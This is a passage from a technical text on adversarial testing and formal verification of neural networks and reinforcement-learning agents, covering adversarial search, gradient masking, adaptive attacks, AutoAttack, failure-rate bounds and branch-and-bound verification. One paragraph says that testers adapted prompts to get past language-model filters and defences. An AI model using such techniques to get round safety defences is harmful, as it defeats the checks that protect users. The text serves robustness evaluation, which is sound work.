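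Across all runs, the imitation policy had 11,227 collisions and the reinforcement learning policy had 16. Both had trained with lead cars driving at 17 to 30 m/s, so the reinforcement learning policy failed only when the lead car could exceed 30 m/s.

An earlier ten-hour test with hand-designed manoeuvres had suggested the opposite ranking. Neither policy crashed, but the imitation policy stayed at least 23.8 metres from the lead car, while the other came within 7.8 metres. Those manoeuvres had missed a flaw in the imitation policy, which keeps accelerating whenever the gap exceeds two seconds, even if the car in front is braking. One adversary learned to exploit this by speeding up and slowing down until the follower was accelerating hard towards it, then braking fully.

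Each training run converged on one such trick, and the trick varied between runs, so a tester needs several runs. As with other attacks, the collision counts don't measure crash rates in normal traffic.

### Predicting failures from weaker versions

A search that measures miss distance can move toward scenarios where the agent comes closer to failing. Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that works when the only signal is whether the agent failed. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes supplies hardly any examples for training a predictor of failures, so they used episodes from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often. These episodes had already been recorded during training.

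Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a network on these records to predict how likely the agent was to fail, given the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration. To test the final agent, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 starting conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Unlike most attacks, this search uses only situations the agent was trained to handle.

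In the driving task, the starting condition was the shape of a race track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. For the humanoid, it was a standing pose. The table shows medians over five agents for the number of episodes, and the time for each approach:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to a failure, random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to a failure, predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
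| Time, random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, predictor and its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The predictor can be useful without accurately estimating how often the final agent fails. If one pose is twice as dangerous as another for every version of the agent, the predictor can rank them correctly while greatly overestimating both risks. The failures of weaker versions are a poor guide when training removes them and leaves different ones. For this reason, a simpler method that reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions but still fell from other poses.

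In *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022) tested the predictor independently on a car's braking controller. They found that its quality varied a lot, because reinforcement learning does not improve a policy steadily and the failures of earlier policies can become a poor guide to those of later ones. It still needed an average of only 6 episodes to find a failure on a simple road, compared with 10,738 for random testing, and 36 compared with 22,252 on a road with a patch of different friction.

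Vardhan and Sztipanovits also fitted a probability distribution to the failures recorded during training and drew new tests from it. Used alone, this method took 4 episodes on the harder road but 3,991 on the simple one. They attribute such poor results to training failures being far from the final controller's failures. When they alternated between the two methods and updated the distribution with each new failure, the search took 3 episodes on the simple road and 5 on the harder one.

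Newer methods aim to limit the effect of a bad first guess. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) corrects its predictor during testing, but a poor initial predictor can still slow testing down. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and recommends spreading tests evenly over the input space if those tasks expose no failures.

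### Importance sampling

A search that concentrates on dangerous situations finds more failures than normal use would produce. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws n situations from a proposal distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and estimates the failure probability as

(1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] cᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in situation xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the weight of that test. A situation that q makes 500 times too common counts for 1/500 as much.

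Suppose one road in 1,000 is icy, and a car crashes on 10% of icy roads and never on others. The true crash probability is 0.0001. In 1,000 random tests, the tester expects one icy road and will probably see no crash. If half the roads are icy under q, 1,000 tests include about 500 icy roads and 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true probability.

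The estimate can be badly wrong if q makes some of the failures too rare. Suppose the car also crashes on half of all foggy roads, and one road in 1,000 is foggy. The true probability is now 0.0006. If q makes only one road in 100,000 foggy, 1,000 tests will almost certainly include no crash in fog, and the estimate stays near 0.0001. If one does occur, its weight of 100 pushes the estimate above 0.1. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who runs the experiment once will almost always underestimate the risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating how often language models produce rare harmful outputs.

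Uesato and colleagues proved that the best q is proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability that the agent fails from x. Because of the square root, the ratio q(x)/p(x) for a start with a 1% failure risk is a tenth of the ratio for a start that always fails, rather than a hundredth. In practice, the tester draws a start from p, keeps it with probability √f(x) using the predictor's estimate of f, and runs the agent only if the start is kept.

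This method needed 750 episodes to estimate the driving agent's failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests as a safeguard, and using their estimate if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes.

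The estimates also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Even after 500,000 random episodes, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank those 36. Using the predictor's estimates to choose gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected. The most recent version was not necessarily the best.

Subset simulation is an alternative when danger can be measured by degree. It splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If a car comes within 10 metres of another in one run in ten, within 5 metres in a tenth of those, and collides in a tenth of those, the collision probability is 0.001. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), industry practitioners report that they already use such methods to test automated driving, but that scenarios with many variables remain a problem.

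### From the simulator to the machine

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, repeated simulated tests on a real robot, a small rover that follows a taped track by camera. Each test adds noise to at most ten small circles in the camera image. They ran 60 noise patterns twice in simulation and once on the rover, which gives 120 comparisons:

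| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The rover reproduced 95% of the simulated failures, but it also failed in nearly half of the cases that had passed in simulation, so a simulated pass was a poor prediction. Sohail and colleagues suggest that differences in friction, lighting and camera behaviour caused these missed failures. The real track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain as much as those differences do.

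Simulators can also produce failures that the policy did not cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark in which a robot correctly places a can in a basket. The physics engine then wrongly calculates that the can overlaps the basket's wall by about two centimetres and pushes them apart so hard that the can flies out at up to 22 metres per second, and the benchmark records a failure. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one model's 44 failures included an error of this kind, although the error did not always decide the outcome.

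To check the cause, Zhou and colleagues replayed each recorded episode exactly, then reran the same actions with one physics setting changed. On the can task, 18 of the 21 failures in which the can flew out became successes when they limited how fast the engine separates objects. Any tester who finds a failure in simulation can run the same check. If the failure disappears after a small change to the solver, the policy is probably not at fault.

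The opposite error, a simulator in which failures can't happen, is harder to notice. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on neural networks that learned to simulate a walking robot from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which included a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of episodes there, but they fell in all 80 episodes run in a conventional physics simulation.

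Adding data from the real machine does not always help. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that fell over when it tried to walk backwards. It never succeeded, so the researchers had no valid recordings of backward walking and could not adjust the simulator to reproduce the fall.

Whether a simulated failure refutes a claim about the real system depends on which parts of the test were real. Lee and colleagues ran the actual prototype of the collision-avoidance program, so their results prove that it gives certain advice for certain inputs. The conclusion that two aircraft would nearly collide also depends on whether the simulated pilots and flight paths are realistic. For a car or a rover, the tester can often repeat the failure on the real machine, and one real failure under conditions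 the claim covers refutes the claim. If that would be too dangerous, the tester can feed the recorded observations to the deployed policy to confirm its decisions, and check separately whether those observations could occur in reality.

No single real run can confirm an estimated failure rate. The rate depends on p as well as on the physics, so if icy roads are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the crash probability in the example without fog is 0.001 rather than 0.0001, even if the simulator models ice accurately.

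## Judging a failure found and a search that found none

A failure found in a network can disappear when someone runs the same input on a different computer. A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret, because either a robust system or a broken attack could explain the result.

### Replaying the failure

The first check is to save the failing input at full precision, run it again and see whether the system still fails. It may not, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and different processors add them in different orders, so the margin varies slightly between machines. This variation can change whether the system fails when the margin is almost zero, and many attacks stop as soon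 as they reach that point.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not seen in earlier years. They therefore published two sets of results. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property when the organisers replayed it. The tolerant scoring also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking the property by up to 10⁻⁶.

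α,β-CROWN won under both scorings, but other results changed completely. On a benchmark of 200 questions about image robustness, the verifier NNV answered "holds" in 190 cases and came first under the strict scoring. Under the tolerant scoring, 19 of those answers counted as wrong, and NNV came last with −1,140 points.

The strict scoring also rewarded answers that were certainly wrong. Every problem in one benchmark contained a counterexample by design, yet two tools received credit for 30 "holds" answers on it, all of which the tolerant scoring penalised.

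However, a tolerance can make a true claim look false. Suppose c is 2.000001 in the two-input network, so the lowest margin in the square is 0.000001 and the claim is true. If the rules let x₁ exceed its limit by 10⁻⁶, the point (1.000001, 0) has a margin of −0.000001 and counts as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the claim while another reported this point as a counterexample, and both answers would be valid under the rules.

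For 2026, Ladner and colleagues removed the tolerance on inputs and limited what a near miss on the output could do:

| Replayed counterexample | Tool that submitted it | Tools that answered "holds" |
|---|---|---|
| Input outside the region by any amount | Loses 150 points | Unaffected |
| Input allowed, output breaks the property exactly | Gains 10 points | Lose 150 points |
| Input allowed, output misses by at most 10⁻⁴ | Gains 10 points | Unaffected |

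In the example, the point (1.000001, 0) is now invalid. The point (1, 0) has a margin of 0.000001, so a tool that submits it still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

The organisers replay every counterexample with the same versions of the software that runs the networks. They ignore the outputs that tools write in their files, because some were missing or differed from the recomputed ones. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the replay also rounds its numbers, so a borderline case might come out differently elsewhere. Keeping the software versions fixed makes the verdict repeatable, but it may still differ from the verdict that exact arithmetic would give.

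Outside a competition, a tester can often avoid the problem by continuing the attack after the margin reaches zero. A counterexample with a margin of −0.01 will usually still be a counterexample on different hardware, while one with a margin of −10⁻⁷ may not. If the attack cannot lower the margin further, the tester should report the case as borderline and replay it on the hardware that the deployed system uses.

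### Checking that it counts as a failure

A separate program should check that the input lies in the allowed region, since the attack's own code may contain a bug. In the 2026 competition, Agate, whose output code had a last-minute bug, received 955 penalties. For images, the tester should also save the altered image in the format the system receives and test it again, because rounding to whole brightness levels can erase a small perturbation.

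A wrong label also counts as a failure only if the correct label is the same for the changed image as for the original. A robustness claim assumes this for every image within ε of the original. The assumption is safe for changes too small to see, but for larger ones a person should look at the image to check. Some wrong labels matter less than others. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that mistaking a German shepherd for a Dobermann may mean little, so on ImageNet it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier outputs a randomly chosen target label.

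If a system uses random numbers, one wrong answer refutes the claim that it never errs, but such errors may be rare. Athalye and colleagues ran each of their images ten times through two randomised defences and counted how many were misclassified every time. One defence classified fewer than 10% of the images correctly at least once, and the other never classified any correctly.

For an agent, the replay should start from an allowed starting state and use the recorded random seed, disturbances and false observations. The failing state has to arise during the episode. A failure found by placing the agent directly in that state refutes a claim about all states, but not a claim about episodes that begin in an allowed starting state. In an observation attack, the program also has to compare each false observation with the true state at that step, because an observation allowed at step 10 may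 be too far from the true state at step 11.

### Gradient masking

When an attack finds nothing, the most common easily overlooked cause is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients do not lead towards nearby failures. For example, let c be 1.99 in the two-input network, and suppose the system now rounds both inputs to one decimal place before using them. At (0.2, 0.1), rounding removes any tiny change to either input, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack never moves, even though the counterexample at (1, 0.1) still exists.

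Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients, and a remedy for each:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | Rounding the input | Run the defence normally, but replace the faulty step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| The gradient is random | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
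| The gradient vanishes or explodes | Repeatedly adjusting the image before classifying it | Search over a different set of variables, from which a smooth function produces the image |

The first remedy works on the rounded network. Rounding changes the input only slightly, so the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the slope. The slope along x₁ is then −2, as in the original network, and following it leads to (1, 0.1). The attacker checks this point on the real system and finds a margin of −0.01, which confirms the failure even if the approximate gradient is inaccurate.

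Several signs suggest that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step does better than many | The longer search is probably stuck |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box one | An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can |
| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient attack misses | A working gradient search should have found failures first |
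| A much larger ε does not increase success | The larger perturbation set contains the smaller one |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Without a limit, an attacker can make any classifier fail |

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more steps should also increase an attack's success rate. If the rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the search was too short. If it stays near zero at every budget, the tester should look at the other signs. The digit classifier that held up much better against a gradient attack than against Square Attack clearly shows the second sign.

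Plotting the loss at many points around an image can also reveal the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence that processes images randomly. The loss surface was spiky, with many low points where a gradient search could get stuck. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, though one significant low point remained. The paper concludes that this plot and one other existing test would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

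Passing these checks does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample that passes the checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. The signs are useful for rejecting an evaluation, but their absence is only weak evidence that it is sound.

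### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model lets an attacker know. Athalye and colleagues applied such attacks to nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, ICLR, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set. The table shows how the accuracy of four of them fell:

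| Defence | Accuracy under the inventors' attacks | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding parts of the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The inventors' own results suggested that their white-box attack was weak, because it left the network 80% accurate, while images crafted on a different network left it only 67% accurate. Under the new attack, the network was less accurate than one with the same kind of training and no encoding, which kept 47% accuracy. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned to resist only a weak attack.

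The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging gradients over random samples. They argue that a robustness claim should not assume an artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one has not made the network more robust.

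Two of the nine defences held up, and both train the network on attacked images. The inventors of the better one had run all the checks for masked gradients themselves. Their claim was also modest, since an attacker could still make the network misclassify about half the images.

After this, researchers routinely included adaptive attacks in their evaluations, but many of these attacks were still too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and have to be tuned to each defence. An inventor who reports a failed adaptive attack has shown only that that attack failed, and has little incentive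 to try much harder.

The same has happened with defences for language models. Developers often test a filter or a specially trained model on a fixed list of known attack prompts and report that few succeed. Testers who know how the defences work have since got past many of them by adapting prompts to each one, by hand or with automated search or reinforcement learning. A low success rate on old prompts shows that the defence handles those prompts, which its developers may have used to build it.

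Changing a defence after the test makes the result out of date. Athalye and colleagues say that the final adaptive attack, like a model's final evaluation on test data, should come after all the design decisions. If the developer fixes the weakness the attack exposed, the tester has to design a new attack for the new version.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard set of attacks makes it harder to report robustness on the basis of one badly tuned search. The most widely used is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

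- a gradient attack on the usual training loss, which adjusts its own step size
- the same attack on a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores
- a search for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

The second attack deals with a simple form of masking. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged, but it pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the usual loss and its gradient to zero. The alternative loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of 1,000 cancels.

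AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues had recommended combining results this way. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another breaks images 41 to 90. Each attack alone leaves the network 50% accurate, but an attacker who tries both on every image leaves it 10% accurate.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also records lower accuracies found with other attacks. Its rules exclude networks that use randomness, have gradients of zero almost everywhere or run an optimisation loop when classifying. Standard gradient attacks are least reliable on these three designs. By 2024, the best networks on its main list, which uses CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255, classified about three-quarters of the attacked images correctly. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues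 measured 47% for the best defence at almost the same ε. Accuracy has improved, but every network on the list still fails on many images, so a claim that any of them withstands all changes within ε is false.

A network's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower the measured figure. The result is most informative for ordinary networks like those on the list. For a defence with an unusual design, AutoAttack is the minimum test, and the tester also needs an attack made for that design.

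### Testing the attack on known failures

Before trusting a search that found no failures, the tester can run the same attack on a system known to fail. If the attack finds no failures there either, finding none in the system under test is little evidence that the system is reliable.

The competition includes a benchmark of this kind. Its designer built a network for each of 100 random logical formulas. Fifty of the formulas have a solution, meaning a combination of true and false values that makes the formula true, and a network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. Each input can take any value from 0 to 1, but a counterexample must consist entirely of zeros and ones, so a point drawn at random from inside the region will never be a counterexample.

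SobolBox, an entrant that relies on sampling and optimisation, found 10 of the 50 counterexamples in 2025. By 2026 it had a mode that rounds its samples to zeros and ones, and it found 49. The 2025 result showed a weakness that a tester could not have seen by running SobolBox on networks whose answers were unknown.

An attack may also succeed on one type of network and fail on another. On the sentence benchmark in 2026, SuperSimple, which uses a standard gradient attack, found 662 violations, as many as any other tool. On a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from such attacks, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. (Hidden counterexamples also expose verifiers that report false proofs.)

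The planted failures should therefore resemble the ones the tester fears. For a classifier, the tester can train a copy of the network without the defence and check that the attack breaks it. For an agent, the tester can check that the attack finds a known weakness in an older version. Finding every planted failure still does not prove that the attack would find an unknown one, because the defence may make the remaining failures hard to reach.

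### SobolBox's unsupported answers

SobolBox also shows the risk of reporting "holds" when a search finds no counterexample. In the 2025 report, it received 55 penalties under the strict scoring and 437 under the tolerant one. Penalties cover wrong answers and reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | Strict scoring | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 21 | 403 |
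| Logical formulas (SAT ReLU) | 33 | 33 |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 437 |

The whole difference comes from 382 "holds" answers on the sentence benchmark. Under the strict scoring, SobolBox received credit for 795 "holds" answers there. α,β-CROWN received credit on all 1,080 questions, for 433 "holds" answers and 647 "violated" answers. So on at least 362 questions, SobolBox received credit for answering "holds" and α,β-CROWN received credit for answering "violated".

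The likely reason is that the counterexamples to these properties fell just short of a violation when the organisers replayed them. Unlike the strict scoring, the tolerant scoring counted these near misses against SobolBox, which turned 382 credits into penalties and lowered its total on the benchmark from 6,950 points to −54,170.

It is safest to call SobolBox's 382 answers unsupported, because it had no proof for any of its "holds" answers. The near misses alone do not prove that all 382 were wrong, since exact arithmetic might show no violation at some of those points, but five other tools each reported more than 630 violations on the benchmark. A search that finds nothing can still look convincing. Under the strict scoring, SobolBox got credit for 1,122 "holds" answers across the main benchmarks, more than PyRAT, a verifier that finished third overall.

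"Unknown" is the right answer after any search that finds nothing. SobolBox never answers "holds" in its special mode for zeros and ones, because its developer recognises that a random search cannot prove that a property is true everywhere. In 2026, SobolBox received only two penalties, both on a benchmark of image-generating networks. On the sentence benchmark, it received neither credit nor a penalty for any "holds" answer.

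### What clean random tests establish

Random tests that find no failure do support a claim about how often the system fails. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests would be less than 5%. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million hours, a tester needs about three million hours without a failure. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

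The bound holds only if the tests are independent draws from the situations the claim is about. A thousand successive frames from one video are closer to one test than to a thousand. Rerunning the same tests after fixing the failures they found doesn't count, because the developer has fitted the system to them. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so a retrained network needs new tests.

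The bound assumes random inputs, so it does not apply to an adversary, who chooses them. Suppose c is 1.999998 in the two-input network. Failures then fill about one two-millionth of the square, and 10,000 random tests will almost certainly find none. The resulting bound of 0.03% is correct for random inputs. But the four-query slope estimate still leads directly to (1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.000002, and an attacker who knows that point can cause a failure 100% of the time.

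A change in the distribution can have a similar effect without an attacker. The car that crashes only on icy roads had a crash rate of 0.01%, so 3,000 tests have about a 74% chance of finding no crash. Finding none would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the crash rate. If the operator moves to a region where half the roads are icy, the crash rate becomes 5%, which is 50 times the bound.

The formula also can't turn a failed attack into a failure rate, because an attack's queries are not independent draws from normal use.

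### What a test report must state

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to make specific, testable claims, such as a stated accuracy at a stated ε against an attacker with full access. They also ask developers to report every setting of the defence, and say that publishing the code and the trained model is perhaps the most useful step. Only four of the nine defences they studied had complete code available at the time.

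A report on an adversarial test needs enough detail for someone else to repeat it:

- **The claim:** the allowed inputs or starting states, the perturbation set, and the margin or other rule that defines a failure.
- **The system:** the exact version of the network and its defences, with the software, hardware and number format.
- **The attacker:** what the tester could see, and any limit on queries that belongs to the claim.
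- **The search:** every attack that the tester ran, including unsuccessful ones, with its settings, number of steps, restarts and random seeds.
- **Checks on the search:** the results with more steps and a larger ε, a comparison with black-box attacks, and the share of planted failures found.
- **Failures:** each failing input at full precision, its margin on replay, and for an agent the whole episode.
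- **Random tests:** how the tester drew the situations, how many tests ran, how many failed, and the resulting bound.

The conclusion should claim no more than the test supports. If a failure is confirmed, the tester can write that the claim is false and attach the input that caused the failure. If the search finds no failure, the tester could write: "Four attacks, each run for 10,000 steps, found no failure on 1,000 images with ε = 8/255. The same attacks found 48 of 50 planted failures. We do not know whether the claim holds for all allowed changes."

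## Proving that no failure exists, and using attacks to do it

When an attack fails, a failure may still exist. A verifier tries to rule this out by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed region. Finding the exact minimum takes too long for most networks, so verifiers start with a bound that is quick to compute and improve it only where it is too low to prove the claim. The two-input network is small enough to show the whole procedure. With c = 2.5, the claim is true and the lowest margin is 0.5, but the quickest bounds do not prove the claim.

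### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every node in the network, one layer at a time. With both inputs between −1 and 1, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is valid but too low, because it allows both ReLUs to output 2 at the same time, even though the first does so only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

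Linear bounds keep track of how each node depends on the inputs. The method CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 touches the ReLU at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

m ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The bound's lowest value is −0.5, at x₁ = 1, so there is still no proof. At the point (1, 0), for example, both sums are 1 and each ReLU outputs 1, but the line gives 1.5. These two errors of 0.5 make up the whole difference between the bound and the true minimum.

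If the bound had been positive, it would have proved that no failure exists. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains that the lines describe a set containing every output the network can produce, so if this larger set contains no failure, neither does the real one. The difficulty is making the larger set small enough. According to *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), most earlier bounding methods either required a lot of computation or gave up tightness to scale.

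### Branch and bound

The linear bound is loose because the verifier doesn't know whether each sum is positive or negative. Branch and bound removes this uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-input network, the verifier first splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

| Case | Bound on the margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |

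The negative half is now proved. In the other half, the verifier splits again, on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

| Case | Exact margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

Every point in the square now belongs to a case with a lowest value of 0.5, so the claim is true.

Once the sign of every sum is fixed, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming finds its lowest margin exactly. A verifier that keeps splitting will therefore always reach an answer eventually, but it can take an enormous amount of time because each split can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of signs. A verifier usually needs to check only a tiny fraction of them, because many sums keep the same sign throughout the region and the verifier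 stops splitting a case as soon as its bound is positive.

Verifiers can also split the input region. In the example, cutting the square at x₁ = 0 proves the property on the left half, with a bound of about 1.17. The bound on the right half rises only to about −0.17, which is too low to prove the property there. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. Image classifiers have thousands, so their verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead.

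*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the method works for any network for which a suitable bounding function is available, so it does not depend on ReLU. Reluplex, by contrast, requires a network made of linear pieces.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in the annual competition, combines CROWN with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Much of its development has gone into getting a better bound from each case, so that it needs fewer splits.

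The α refers to adjustable slopes. When a ReLU's input may have either sign, every line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU, so the verifier can use gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the highest final bound. The β refers to the conditions that define a case. The calculation above minimised each bound over the whole square, including points outside the case. This did not lower the bounds, because the minimising points happened to satisfy the conditions. In other networks they may not, and including the conditions in the calculation then gives a higher bound.

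Constraining several ReLUs together tightens the bound further. In the two-input network, bounding each ReLU with a separate line allows the two outputs to add up to as much as 2 + x₁, but their true total never exceeds 1 + x₁. Using this joint limit gives m ≥ 1.5 − x₁ ≥ 0.5, which proves the claim without splitting. α,β-CROWN searches for such joint limits, called cutting planes.

Clip-and-Verify, which the developers added in 2025, discards the parts of a case that the current bound already proves safe. The first linear bound, 0.5 − x₁, is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so three-quarters of the square needs no further checking. In the remaining strip, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2. This narrower range brings the line above each ReLU closer to it, and the new bound on the margin is 0.1, which is positive and so completes the proof. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the developers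 say that clipping can cut the problem size and running time by more than half when verifying one kind of stability certificate for controllers.

### The bracket around robust accuracy

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on this share. The share of images that a verifier proves robust is a lower bound, because the classifier may also be robust on images for which the proof did not finish. Images that it labels correctly but that were neither broken by the attack nor proved robust are undecided.

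Konstantin Kaulen measured lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy for six image classifiers, which Ladner and colleagues describe. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) introduced the method used to train them, which combines the loss on attacked images with a loss computed from interval bounds to make the finished network easier to verify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. For the first network in the table, it proved robustness on 66.04% of the images and ran out of time on 6.58%. For the other 27.38%, the network misclassified either the original image or a counterexample. Its robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%.

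| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy, at least | Robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

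Ranking networks by only one of the bounds can give the wrong order. For CIFAR-10 with ε at 2/255, the standard network has higher verified accuracy, but the wide one has higher accuracy under attack. Their ranges overlap, so either could be more robust.

Narrowing the ranges takes a lot of computation. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 images across all six networks. At 1,000 seconds each, these unfinished attempts alone add up to about 35 days.

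### Attacking before proving

An attack often takes seconds and a proof may take hours, so most verifiers look for a counterexample first. NNV tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it computes any bounds, while Agate runs an attack and a proof in parallel. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes a verifier that repeats a gradient attack with various settings for every property and abandons a proof early if the proof is likely to run out of time.

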